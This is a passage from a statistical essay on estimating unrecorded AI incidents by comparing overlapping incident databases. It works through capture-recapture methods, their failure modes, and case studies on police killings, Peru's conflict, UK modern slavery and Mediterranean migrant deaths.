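| All three | 359 |

None of the counts is 0 now, so the formula works. It gives:

**359 × 216,725 × 21,217 × 31,558 / (226 × 6,405 × 2,995) ≈ 12 million unseen entries**

That would be nearly 100,000 a year since 1902, but the corpus has only about 5,200 a year even in its busiest decade. The three other models that fit perfectly don't help in choosing a better figure. Assuming that ASN and B3A are independent among entries missing from the other sources gives 224,000 unseen. The same assumption gives 1.07 million for B3A and the other sources among entries missing from ASN, and 20 million for ASN and the other sources among entries missing from B3A. Interaction terms make the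 calculation possible, but the estimates vary nearly a hundredfold depending on the model.

The main problem is the tiny overlap between ASN and the other sources, which share only 585 entries. This is partly due to how Kolomiiets built the corpus. Before the main matching step, a filter compares ASN with the current American accident file and with Wikidata. If records agree on the date, the number of deaths and the aircraft model, it keeps one and hides the others. The published data contain no trace of the hidden records, so an accident in both ASN and the American file can appear to be in only one. This is harmless for a catalogue, which needs only one good record per accident, but it removes the matches that capture-recapture needs. No interaction term can restore them, because the published data don't show how many there were.

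The lists also cover different aircraft. B3A includes only those with at least six seats, counting the crew's, while the official files contain many smaller ones. A fair comparison would require removing the small aircraft first, but the corpus identifies the aircraft type for only 15.6% of its entries.

So Kolomiiets was right to drop the estimate, though having the lists in one file did not by itself rule one out. Someone could go back to the original databases, restrict them to the same aircraft and match them again. Even then, the importing problem would remain in another form, because the compilations partly rewrite official reports and the overlaps alone would not show how much they had copied. The filtering mistake is easier to avoid. Anyone merging AIID, AIAAIC and AIM should keep the three original lists and a record of every match, because a clean merged catalogue may no longer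 contain the overlap.

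## When some incidents are easier to catch than others

Even lists with no connection to each other are dependent if both find the same incidents easier to catch, which statisticians call *heterogeneous catchability*.

Suppose 2,000 incidents happen in a year, 100 of them severe and 1,900 mild. Two lists each have a 90% chance of catching any given severe incident and a 10% chance of catching any given mild one. Whether one list catches an incident has no effect on whether the other does.

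| | Incidents | On A | On B | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 1 |
| Mild | 1,900 | 190 | 190 | 19 | 1,539 |
| All | 2,000 | 280 | 280 | 100 | 1,540 |

The two-list formula gives 280 × 280 / 100 = 784, which is 61% too low. The odds ratio between the lists is 1 among severe incidents and among mild ones, but 4.75 for all incidents together. This is because about a third of the incidents on A are severe, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest, so those on A are much more likely to be on B as well (36% against 10%). *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (Bhuyan and Chatterjee, 2022) credits this observation to a 1949 paper by Chandra Sekar and Deming.

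If *p* is an incident's chance of appearing on each list, the two-list estimate will be about:

**N × (mean of p)² / (mean of p²)**

In the example, the mean of *p* is 0.14 and the mean of *p*² is 0.05, so the estimate is 2,000 × 0.0196 / 0.05 = 784. The estimate is too low whenever *p* varies, because the mean of the squares is then larger than the square of the mean. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, consider chances that vary smoothly around an average of 11%, rather than between two distinct groups. The two lists together then hold 20% of the population, and the estimate is five-ninths of the true total.

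The estimate can also be too high if the lists tend to catch different kinds of incidents. Suppose list B is a file of consumer complaints that catches 30% of mild incidents but only 10% of severe ones, because people with serious injuries go to court instead. B then has 580 incidents, of which 66 are also on A, and the estimate is 2,461.

With three lists, the error can be much larger. If a third list catches severe and mild incidents at the original rates of 90% and 10%, about 75 incidents will be on all three lists, 25 on each pair alone and 155 on each list alone. The log-linear model that allows dependence between every pair of lists then estimates a total of about 18,000, nine times the truth, because its assumption about the three-way term is badly wrong here. Binette and Steorts prove that when each incident has the same chance of appearing on every list, variation in that chance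 between incidents always makes the two-list estimate too low, but can make estimates from three or more lists too high or too low. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* similarly warns that ignoring such differences can bias a total in arbitrary ways.

### Splitting the incidents into groups

If the records show how severe each incident was, the analyst can apply the formula to each severity group separately, which is called stratification. The severe incidents give 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 and the mild ones give 190 × 190 / 19 = 1,900, which add up to the true total of 2,000. The analyst should match the records first and then classify each incident by a single rule. Otherwise, an incident labeled severe in one list and mild in the other would not be counted in the overlap.

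Splitting the lists makes the estimate less precise because only 19 incidents in the mild group appear on both lists. With Chapman's correction, the unsplit lists give a narrow 95% interval of 684 to 878, which excludes the true total. The split lists give an estimate of 1,923, with an interval of about 1,220 to 2,620.

It also assumes that at least one list is equally likely to catch every incident in a group. Suppose half of the mild incidents have a 15% chance of appearing on each list and the other half have a 5% chance, perhaps because they happened in countries with fewer technology reporters. The lists would still hold 190 mild incidents each, but would share about 24. The estimate for the mild group would fall to 1,520, and the total to 1,620. The analyst could split again by country, but each split leaves fewer shared incidents in each group.

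A covariate model avoids the need for so many groups. It uses details such as severity, country and type of harm to estimate each recorded incident's chance of being on at least one list. In the original example, that chance is 99% for a severe incident and 19% for a mild one. Each recorded severe incident therefore represents about 1.01 incidents, and each mild one about 5.26. The lists contain 99 distinct severe incidents and 361 mild ones, so the estimated total is again 2,000.

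*drpop (2021)*, which presents software for covariate models, explains that these models still need an assumption about dependence between lists. They usually assume that two lists are independent among incidents with the same recorded details. This is weaker than assuming independence overall, but it fails if the records leave out a detail that matters, such as whether the victim could afford a lawyer. Records can also be missing details that databases try to collect. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates (2026)* extends the approach to incomplete records and applies it to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

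### Groups that nobody recorded

A latent class model tries to find the groups from the overlaps alone. It assumes that every incident belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that the lists are independent within each class. The chance of any combination of lists is then:

**sum over the classes of (share of incidents in the class) × (chance of that combination within the class)**

For example, the chance that a severe incident is on A and B but not C is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Severe incidents are 5% of the total, so they contribute 0.05 × 0.081 to the overall chance of that combination.

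Three lists are too few to estimate even a two-class model, which has eight unknowns (six chances of capture, one class share and the total) but only seven counts to estimate them from. Binette and Steorts cite a proof that the number of lists must be at least twice the number of classes, so two classes require four lists and three require six. Adding classes until the model fits doesn't help because, as Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out, a model with enough classes can reproduce any set of probabilities, including any probability of being on no list. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation (2020)* found that recent human rights applications had relied on families of latent class models that could not determine a unique total.

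### Different totals from identical lists

The severe and mild incidents show how large this problem can be. The next table has four populations, one per row, in which each incident is equally likely to appear on any of three lists. All four produce the same expected counts, with 280 incidents on each list, 100 shared by each pair and about 75 on all three.

| Severe incidents | Chance on each list | Mild incidents | Chance on each list | True total |
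|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 100% | 1,495 | 14% | 1,566 |
| 100 | 90% | 1,900 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 139 | 81% | 3,342 | 5% | 3,481 |
| 163 | 77% | 7,717 | 2% | 7,880 |

We can make the total as large as we like by further lowering the chance of catching mild incidents and adjusting the other numbers. The lists would look the same each time, so no test of fit could show which row was right.

Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that the total is generally *not identifiable* when catchability varies, unless the analyst imposes extra conditions. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can imply very different population sizes while predicting essentially the same observations, even in very large samples.

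Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives two examples that are harder to dismiss than one with arbitrarily chosen groups. In one of them, researchers sample animals five times. One model assumes the chances of capture follow a beta distribution, and the other assumes a logit-normal distribution. Both are standard choices, and their predictions for the observed counts differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. But for every 100 animals seen, one model implies 156 unseen and the other 83.

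His other example shows that the problem doesn't come only from animals that are nearly impossible to catch. Every animal in it has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six samples. Two different distributions still predict identical data, one with 22 unseen animals per 100 seen and the other with 15, a smaller gap than in the previous example.

Later papers qualify Link's result, but the difficulty remains for incident counts. *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives a criterion for when a family of models determines the total. This helps an analyst who knows that catchability follows, say, a beta distribution, but nobody knows this about AI incidents. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that a fuller version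 of the likelihood gives a definite estimate without assuming a particular distribution, but that estimate approaches the lowest total compatible with the data. For the lists in the table, that would be 1,566, even if 7,880 incidents had happened.

### Bayesian mixtures

A Bayesian mixture model allows many hidden classes and uses a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, to weigh populations that fit equally well. It produces a range of totals based on both the lists and the prior. When the total is not identifiable, the prior still affects the estimate however much data is collected, and the estimate will generally not converge to the truth.

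These models can also be hard to compute. Binette and Steorts fitted one to records of 8,234 potential victims of modern slavery in the Netherlands. Their 200 separate runs settled around two different values for the share of victims on no list, and runs a thousand times longer did not resolve the disagreement. An analyst who ran the model only once could have reported either value without noticing the problem.

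The approach is still useful when the prior is reasonable and the analyst tests alternatives. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies it to 1,562 recorded incidents in which migrants died or went missing between 2014 and 2025. The paper sorts the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. The hidden classes stay the same throughout, but the share of incidents in each varies by year and season. Each class also has its own distribution of deaths per incident, so the model can estimate both the number of unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them.

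The model estimates 2,170 to 2,952 incidents, with 31,922 to 41,413 deaths, compared with 25,712 recorded deaths. The chance that at least one source reported an incident rises from just over 60% for incidents with few deaths to about 75% for larger ones. Because the missing incidents tend to be smaller, multiplying the recorded deaths by the ratio of estimated to recorded incidents would overstate the death toll. The same approach could suit AI incidents, where one entry may involve a single victim or thousands.

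Most of the estimates changed little when Zens and Sigman regrouped the sources, changed the time periods or tried 243 alternative priors. But every version of the analysis assumes that sources are independent within a class. If journalists often repeat what charities tell them about the same kind of shipwreck, the estimates will be too low.

The four lists also come from one database, whose staff may not have recorded every source that reported an incident. Zens and Sigman expect such omissions to make the estimated number of missing incidents too low. In the two-list formula, though, losing shared records makes the estimate too high, so the direction of this error seems uncertain. Dividing AIID's attached reports into news, official and company lists would raise the same problem, since an editor who already has three news articles may not look for a court filing.

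### When lists also influence each other

Unequal catchability and copying can occur together, and either can produce the same counts. The counts in the severe and mild example could also come from 2,000 equally catchable incidents if B's editors often pick up incidents from A. The odds ratio would be 4.75 in both cases. Splitting by severity would correct the estimate if catchability differed by severity, but would not change it if B's editors were copying from A.

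*Estimation of Population Size with Heterogeneous Catchability and Behavioural Dependence* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2021) combines both causes in one model for three lists. For one share of the population, presence or absence on the second list is always the same as on the first. Other shares have the same match between another pair of lists or across all three, and the rest of the population appears on each list independently. Each person also has their own chance of being caught. One application is legionnaires' disease in the Netherlands, with 373 patients in the notification register, 261 in laboratory results and 663 in hospital records. Earlier research had found strong dependence between the first two lists, and region, age and type of laboratory test made some patients easier to catch.

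The model's parameters are easier to interpret than log-linear terms, since an analyst can ask what share of incidents one tracker takes from another. But the model has eight unknowns for seven counts even before it allows for differences between individual incidents. Allowing for those differences adds more unknowns, and Chatterjee and Bhuyan acknowledge that three lists cannot identify them all. They use a Bayesian method, so the priors have to supply the missing information. For AI incidents, it would be better to get some of that information directly, for example by asking editors how often they search another database for new entries.

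### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao's method estimates a minimum number of incidents instead of the total. It uses only the number of incidents seen once (f1) and the number seen twice (f2).

Consider a group of incidents that all have the same chance *p* of appearing on each of three independent lists. The expected numbers are in proportion to:

- (1 − p)³ on no list
- 3p(1 − p)² on one list
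- 3p²(1 − p) on two lists

The ratio of incidents seen once to incidents seen twice is (1 − p)/p. The ratio of unseen incidents to incidents seen once is a third of that. If every incident were equally easy to catch, the number unseen would therefore be f1 × (f1/f2) / 3.

When catchability varies, incidents seen once are harder to catch on average than those seen twice. The average value of (1 − p)/p is therefore higher among them, and there must be more unseen incidents than the equal-chance calculation suggests. This gives:

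**unseen ≥ f1² / (3 × f2)**

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, prove the general version with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For T lists, the right-hand side is (T − 1)/T × f1² / (2 × f2). They also derive the general version from a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, to account for code elements that had not yet appeared.

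The three-list example from the discussion of log-linear models has 800 distinct incidents, of which 680 are on one list and 100 are on two. The lower bound on the number of unseen incidents is 680² / 300 = 1,541, so the total is at least about 2,341. The variance formula in Chao and Colwell gives a 95% interval of roughly 2,000 to 2,780 for this minimum total. If the bound's assumptions hold, six of the eight log-linear models gave totals that were too low. The bound is consistent with the all-pairs estimate of 6,800, but also with totals as different as 3,000 and 30,000.

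The bound is close to the true total if unseen incidents are about as hard to catch as those seen once. Differences in how easy the easier incidents are to catch have little effect on how close the bound is, since those incidents rarely end up unseen or on only one list. In the severe and mild example with three lists, the bound is 1,566, the lowest total in the table above. It is 22% below the true 2,000, but much closer than the log-linear estimate of 18,000.

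### When the bound fails

The argument assumes that any given incident is equally likely to appear on each list. If one list is much larger than the others, the estimated minimum can exceed the true number of incidents. Suppose three independent lists catch 50%, 5% and 5% of 2,000 incidents that are all equally easy to catch. About 998 incidents will be on exactly one list and 98 on exactly two, which gives an estimated minimum of about 4,500. This matters for AI trackers because AIM is far larger than AIID. The problem is smaller for the invented lists of 390, 290 and 260 incidents because their lengths are more similar.

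The lists must also be independent once each incident's catchability is taken into account. Copying moves incidents from f1 to f2, which makes the bound lower and less informative but still valid. If editors avoid incidents that another database already covers, f2 is too small and the bound can be too high. Missed matches can also make the bound too high, because each one turns an incident seen twice into two incidents seen once. If the analyst missed the matches for 20 of the 100 incidents on exactly two lists, f1 would rise to 720, f2 would fall to 80 and the bound would rise from 2,341 to 2,980. False records also raise the bound, because most of them appear on only one list.

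The number of lists also matters. The original formula in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) leaves out the factor (T − 1)/T and would give 3,112 for the invented lists. The formula relies on an approximation for many samples and small chances of capture, and Chao recommends at least five samples.

Even when the assumptions hold, chance can push the estimated minimum above the true total. Chao tested the formula on 135 rabbits in an enclosure. It gave 134, while a standard method that assumes every animal is equally easy to catch gave 96. She also applied the formula to 14 sets of sightings of Edinburgh's 420 taxis. The estimates ranged from 253 to 691, and five were above 420. The highest came from a set in which observers saw only five taxis twice.

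Chao and Colwell also warn against comparing bounds between populations when the rarely seen members vary a lot, because the gap between the bound and the true number may differ from one population to another. A rising bound therefore does not show that incidents are becoming more common.

### Harms with almost no chance of being recorded

Suppose we add 10,000 private harms to the 2,000 incidents in the severe and mild example, bringing the true total to 12,000. Each added harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each list. Examples might be a person gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot, or a biased credit model rejecting an applicant. Each list gains about ten entries, and the two lists will almost certainly share none of them. The ordinary estimate rises from 784 to 841. If the analyst groups these harms with the mild incidents, the stratified estimate rises from 2,000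 to about 2,205.

Putting the private harms in their own group doesn't help, because we can infer almost nothing about their number from ten entries on each list and no overlap. If these harms have no chance of being recorded, the lists will be the same whether there are none or a million.

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, explain why a very small chance of catching an incident is almost as bad as no chance. Even if an analyst knew the chance *p* of catching each recorded incident, each one would have to count as 1/*p* incidents. An incident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught would add 1,000 to the estimated total if it was caught and nothing if it wasn't. When the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error of this estimate is infinite.

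Johndrow and colleagues propose estimating only the incidents whose chance of reaching at least one list is above some threshold. With 2,000 incidents above a 5% threshold, the typical error would be no more than about 195 if the analyst knew each recorded incident's chance, which is unrealistic. A threshold excludes the incidents that make estimation hardest, but Link's example with a 5% minimum shows that it does not always make the answer unique. Johndrow and colleagues also find that estimating this smaller total often gives a lower error than estimating the whole population directly, even when the analyst wants to know the whole population.

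A threshold would make it clearer what an estimate of AI incidents means. An estimate from news trackers and regulators' files might reasonably cover injuries that someone could recognise and report. To count harms that nobody noticed or connected with an AI system, researchers would have to examine a sample of the system's users or decisions, including those not linked to any complaint.

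## What happened when these methods counted other hidden events

Researchers have used overlapping lists to estimate the number of killings by US police, deaths in Peru's internal conflict, victims of modern slavery in the UK and deadly incidents on the central Mediterranean migration route. As with AI incidents, the people responsible often had reasons to keep quiet, and the organisations keeping the lists noticed some kinds of event more than others. The four cases differ mainly in how much later evidence there is to check the estimates against.

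| | On at least one list | Estimated total | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings by US police, 2003–09 and 2011 | 5,324 | 7,427 | A nearly complete press count, for a later year |
| Deaths in Peru's conflict, 1980–2000 | 21,951 | 69,280 | A large new government list |
| Potential victims of modern slavery, UK, 2013 | 2,744 | 10,000 to 13,000 | Only tests within the same lists |
| Deadly incidents, central Mediterranean, 2014–25 | 1,562 | 2,170 to 2,952 | None yet |

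### Killings by US police

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics ran a programme that was meant to record every death during an arrest. The FBI collected reports of homicides from police forces, including killings by their own officers. Banks, Couzens and colleagues compared the two lists for the Bureau in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (2015). They found 1,681 killings on both lists, 1,939 only on the Bureau's and 1,704 only on the FBI's. They then applied the two-list formula separately to groups defined by age and race, and estimated that another 2,103 killings were on neither list. Each list covered a little under half of the estimated total.

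The lists had no names in common, so the researchers required the police agency, the victim's sex and the year to agree, then compared dates, ages and race. When a match was uncertain, they decided at random whether to accept it, according to its probability, and they repeated the process 1,000 times. The estimated coverage varied by less than two percentage points. But every run relied on the same agency codes, so repetition could not reveal errors in them. In Iowa, Minnesota and Arkansas, both lists had killings for 2011 but none of them matched. Either wrong codes or a real lack of overlap could explain this.

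Banks and colleagues admitted that they could not test whether the two lists were independent. They argued that reporting a death to one list could make a report to the other either more or less likely, so these effects should largely cancel out. They also only needed to know whether the Bureau's list was nearly complete. They estimated its coverage at 49%, and if some killings were easier to catch than others, the true coverage would be even lower, so the list was far from complete in either case.

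*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) focused more on the total. Lum and Ball worked for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which estimates deaths in conflicts, and they thought it implausible that the two lists were independent. Twenty-six states found deaths for the Bureau's list through the press alone, and a killing that attracted journalists was probably more likely to reach the FBI too.

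To estimate the dependence, they used lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, with at least three lists for each country. Depending on the country, between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists were positively dependent. Applying the odds ratios from those countries to the American counts gave a total of around 10,000 killings, with 47% on neither list. That total implies an odds ratio of about 2.4 between the two American lists.

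Some police agencies had reported nothing to either list, and adjusting the odds ratio could not correct for this. The estimate of 7,427 includes no killings by their officers. Banks and colleagues calculated a second estimate, assuming that these agencies had as many killings as the others, which lowers the Bureau's estimated coverage to 36% and implies a total of about 9,900. They thought this total was too high, because agencies on only one list averaged 1.5 killings, compared with 5.2 for those on both, and agencies on neither were probably more like the former. Lum and Ball did not adjust for agencies on neither list, but wrote that doing so could add another 30% to their own figure.

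A much better list appeared in 2015, when *The Guardian* began searching local news for every death caused by police. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared this list with official death certificates. It found 487 deaths in both sources, 599 only in *The Guardian*'s list and 36 only in the certificates, and estimated that 44 were in neither. *The Guardian* had found 93% of the estimated total of 1,166.

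This estimate depends far less on the assumption that the lists are independent, because one of them is nearly complete. Doubling the odds ratio would add only 44 deaths, or 4%, whereas it would add more than a quarter to the estimate from the two official lists. Feldman and colleagues tested a dependence value of 0.93, which they describe as the highest correlation in Lum and Ball's paper. In that paper, however, 0.93 is the share of pairs of lists in Kosovo that were positively dependent. The test is still useful because their model treats 0.93 as the logarithm of an odds ratio of 2.5, close to the 2.4 that Lum and Ball's total implies. It raises the total only to 1,233.

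| Estimate | Killings a year |
|---|---|
| Two official lists, assumed independent | 928 |
| The same, adjusted for silent agencies | about 1,240 |
| Lum and Ball, adjusted for dependence | about 1,250 |
| Lum and Ball, with another 30% for silent agencies | about 1,625 |
| Press reports and death certificates, 2015 | 1,166 |

The last row covers a later year and uses a slightly different definition, so this is only a rough check. If the number of killings did not change much, the original estimate was about 20% too low, as Lum and Ball had suspected. Correcting for either dependence or missing agencies would roughly close the gap, but correcting for both overshoots by almost 40%. The press count therefore cannot show which problem was bigger.

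The press count is not fully independent of the death certificates either, because reporters and coroners often both rely on what the police tell them. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) found 46% more under-reported police killings in counties where law enforcement can certify the cause of death than in comparable neighbouring counties. If the police also keep such a death out of the news, neither source will count it.

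The death certificates show that an official record can include an event without identifying it. Feldman and colleagues traced 991 of *The Guardian*'s cases by name and found that 55% of the certificates had no code for police involvement. Most of these classified the death as an ordinary assault. Only six of 46 deaths following the use of a Taser had the right code. Hospital records or accident files could similarly contain many harms from AI without mentioning AI. The same kind of search, starting from AI incidents already known from the news, would show how often this happens.

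In mid-2015 the Bureau redesigned its programme to search the news first and then ask police and coroners for details. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that this produced an estimate of 1,900 arrest-related deaths in a year, though the figure includes suicides, accidents and natural deaths. A similar search might work for deaths and serious injuries involving AI, if someone recognises the AI's role. It would improve the estimate more than a better model of two lists that each miss half the cases.

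### Deaths in Peru's internal conflict

Maoist guerrillas called the Shining Path fought the Peruvian state from 1980 to 2000. In 2003, Peru's truth commission combined the testimony it had collected with five other lists and estimated that 69,280 people had died, more than three times the number documented. It attributed 46% of the deaths to the Shining Path and 30% to the state.

The lists were badly suited to estimating the Shining Path's share of the killings. One human rights organisation had recorded 2,933 killings by the state and only 78 by the Shining Path. The commission's own list had 9,034 of the 9,336 documented Shining Path killings, so the lists overlapped very little on these killings. The commission therefore estimated the combined total for both sides and subtracted an estimate for the state, which left 31,331 killings by the Shining Path. It also merged its four smallest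 lists into one, which made the calculation manageable but discarded the overlaps between them. In *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, Manrique-Vallier, Ball (who had worked on the original estimate) and Sulmont (2019) acknowledge that the result rested on untestable assumptions.

The economist Silvio Rendón argued that the subtraction inflated the total and could even imply a negative number of killings. His direct estimate of killings by the Shining Path was 18,341. In their reply for HRDAG, Manrique-Vallier and Ball argued that Rendón's method suffered from selection bias and was worse than the commission's, though they did not defend the commission's figures as such. In HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), they explain that the commission had to estimate Shining Path violence indirectly because earlier human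 rights work had largely ignored it.

A government survey published in 2006 provides a better test than either side's theory. It listed 12,442 killings by the Shining Path, of which 4,090 were already in the commission's data. If Rendón's total were right, the commission's data would have contained 51% of all Shining Path victims, so about half of the survey's victims should have been in it, but only a third were. The ordinary two-list formula gives 9,336 × 12,442 / 4,090, or about 28,400 killings.

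That is much closer to the commission's figure, although it again assumes independence. The true total would be lower if families who had already testified to the commission tended to skip the survey, or if the researchers missed matches between differently spelled names. But these problems would have to be enormous to bring the total down to Rendón's estimate of 18,341, a total that implies an odds ratio of about 0.06. Rendón replied that the 17,687 Shining Path killings now documented are closer to his estimate than to the commission's. This is weak support for his estimate, because the documented number is a minimum. For his estimate to be right, the lists must have found 96% of the victims.

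With the new list, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues could estimate killings by the Shining Path directly, at about 29,800. They used a latent class model, but the results still depended heavily on how they divided the country. Their estimate of killings by the state fell from 33,840 with no regional division to 17,621 when they divided Peru into 12 regions. In central Ayacucho, which had 3,533 recorded killings by the state, a log-linear model estimated 7,699 and the latent class model 4,367.

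Two of the researchers ran the calculations while the third, who had not seen the results, decided how to subdivide the areas where the models disagreed, to avoid choosing regions that gave a convenient answer. The commission had grouped more than 3,000 victims whose killers were unknown with the victims of minor perpetrators. These 3,000 were probably a mixture of people killed by the state and people killed by the Shining Path, two groups with very different chances of being recorded. The new model instead estimates who killed each of them. Analysts will face the same problem with AI incidents in which nobody knows which company's model was responsible, and "unknown developer" would be a poor group to analyse separately.

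Their final estimates of all deaths were 58,234 (interval 56,741 to 61,289) and a "more liberal" 65,958 (interval 61,462 to 75,387). The two intervals do not overlap, even though the same researchers produced both from the same lists, so the choice of model adds more uncertainty than either interval shows. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* reanalysed the commission's original data under a different assumption and got 69,970. This is very close to the 2003 estimate but provides only limited confirmation, because both come from the same records.

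The most serious problem with the Peru estimate was in the data, and fixing it required a new list. If harms from small developers or in poorer countries appear on only one AI tracker, even a sophisticated model will have almost no overlap from which to estimate them. Commissioning a list specifically to find those harms would be more useful than a more sophisticated model.

### Modern slavery in the UK

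The UK's Home Office estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, and the figure became part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015. The estimate was based on five lists, kept by local authorities, police (including the National Crime Agency), other government organisations, charities and the general public. The lists included 2,744 people in total, and 2,523 of them (92%) were on only one list.

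Here the overlaps are so small that the estimated total varies widely depending on which two lists are compared. Applying the two-list formula to the counts that Binette and Steorts reproduce gives about 9,700 victims for charities and police, 11,600 for police and government, and 18,300 for charities and government. The public's reports and the charities' list have one person in common, which would give an estimate of 190,000. The Home Office combined the overlaps in a log-linear model to produce its estimate.

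Analysts have little outside information for judging how the lists depend on each other. Chan and colleagues explain that a single trusted person or agency usually matches the lists, and that for security reasons the analysts may know nothing about a list except an uninformative label, so they can't tell why two lists share nobody. For example, no one was on both the local authorities' list and the public's, but this would happen by chance about 13% of the time. If European and Californian officials matched their confidential reports of AI incidents, they would need to publish how companies came to report the incidents as well as how many reports matched.

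Critics of the slavery estimates questioned their assumptions, stability and accuracy. The statistician Richard Cormack had made similar objections to uses of the method in epidemiology in 1999, writing that many estimates were "not scientifically justified by the underlying data". Researchers who had produced the main slavery estimates replied in print. One of them, Bernard Silverman, also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' method for lists with empty overlaps, which addresses the instability. But he has acknowledged that there is no "ground truth" for checking any of the estimates.

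Binette and Steorts use a partial substitute devised by Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal, two of the researchers who had answered Cormack. It treats one list as if it were the whole population. For example, the police list has 1,169 people, of whom 995 are on no other list. An analyst can hide those 995, use the overlaps between the other lists among the remaining 174 to estimate the size of the police list, and compare the estimate with 1,169.

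The simplest version of this test uses only the published counts. Charities knew of 68 people on the police list and government organisations knew of 81, with 5 known to both, so the estimate is 68 × 81 / 5 = 1,102. The next table shows the same calculation for the other two large lists.

| List treated as the whole population | Two-list estimate | True size |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 1,102 | 1,169 |
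| Government organisations | 405 | 807 |
| Charities | 340 | 567 |

The first estimate is very good and the others are 40% to 50% too low. Each relies on the same five people, so chance could explain much of the error, but all three errors are in the direction positive dependence would produce. More complex models that use all the lists might do better.

The test can expose a method that fails even on people who are known to exist. Passing it would not prove that the national estimate was right, because everyone on the police list has come to the attention of at least one organisation, and people who never have may be much harder to find. Anyone with matched records from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM could run the same test by estimating the known size of AIM from the incidents it shares with the other two.

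### Deaths in the central Mediterranean

The database Zens and Sigman used is more like AIID than the other sources are, because one team at the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, collects the reports on every incident. The UN and other international organisations reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, charities 17% and governments 11%.

The 1,562 incidents range from single deaths (35% of incidents) to an April 2015 shipwreck with 1,022 deaths. Zens and Sigman reject estimating the number of people by copying each incident's row once for every death, because the shipwreck would then count as 1,022 separate pieces of evidence about how the sources overlap instead of one. For the same reason, an analyst could enter the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as one incident with thousands of victims.

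The model's central estimates are 2,482 incidents and 35,521 deaths. These imply that unrecorded incidents killed about 11 people each on average, compared with 16.5 for recorded ones. Scaling up the recorded deaths in proportion to the incidents would instead give about 40,900 deaths.

The IOM has also changed how it collects data. Until 2017 its team relied mainly on the media and on reports from migrants landing in Italy. It later added reports from Libya, used more charities and gained more dedicated staff. Still, the estimated chance that at least one source reported an incident stayed fairly stable throughout. Zens and Sigman suspect that two trends offset each other: large incidents became easier to detect, while the average incident became smaller and therefore harder to detect. Average deaths per recorded incident fell from almost 20 in 2014 to fewer than 5 in 2025. Stable overall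 coverage of AI incidents could similarly hide better coverage of car crashes and a growing number of less visible harms from chatbots.

Combining the estimated deaths with data on attempted crossings suggests a risk of death of up to 3.5% per attempt. This risk is equivalent to an AI incident rate, and it is uncertain because the numbers of deaths and crossings are both uncertain.

Nobody has yet checked the totals against an outside source. In simulations, the model's 95% intervals contained the true number of missed incidents 95.5% of the time and the true number of missed deaths 93.5% of the time. The simulations are good evidence that the calculations work on populations like the simulated ones, but they can't show whether the model's assumptions hold at sea. A simpler model that treats the sources as independent gives similar or somewhat lower totals. This is somewhat reassuring, but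 the simpler model uses the same records.

Those records have flaws that a better model could not remove. When witnesses disagree about the number of deaths, the IOM uses the most conservative verified figure, which lowers the estimated death toll. Zens and Sigman suggest going back through the incidents to find sources that the IOM's team failed to record, though they warn that this would take a lot of work. They also recommend matching the database with others, such as the UNITED List of Refugee Deaths. That list focuses on media reports, so some of the overlap would probably occur because both teams had read the same articles.

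## Ranges and random audits in place of the independence assumption

The estimates for police killings, Peru and modern slavery all depended on the strength of the dependence between lists, which analysts could not measure from the lists alone. An analyst who cannot defend independence can instead report the range of totals implied by plausible levels of dependence, or make one of the lists a random sample so that independence holds by design.

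### A range in place of a single total

If two lists contain 390 and 290 incidents, with 60 in common, then 1,265 × θ incidents are missing from both, where θ is the odds ratio between the lists. If θ could be anything from 0.5 to 3, the total number of incidents is between 1,253 and 4,415. Varying θ in this way is called a sensitivity analysis.

The economist Charles Manski developed a more systematic version called partial identification. It starts with what the data imply without any assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time, so readers can stop at the last one they accept.

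| Assumption about the odds ratio | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | No limit |
| At least 1 | 1,885 | No limit |
| Between 0.5 and 3 | 1,253 | 4,415 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 1,885 | 4,415 |

The total has a maximum only if θ has an upper limit, and that limit is usually the hardest part to justify. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using Manski's bounds with incident databases, though it studies how automation turns failures into harm, not how many incidents occur.

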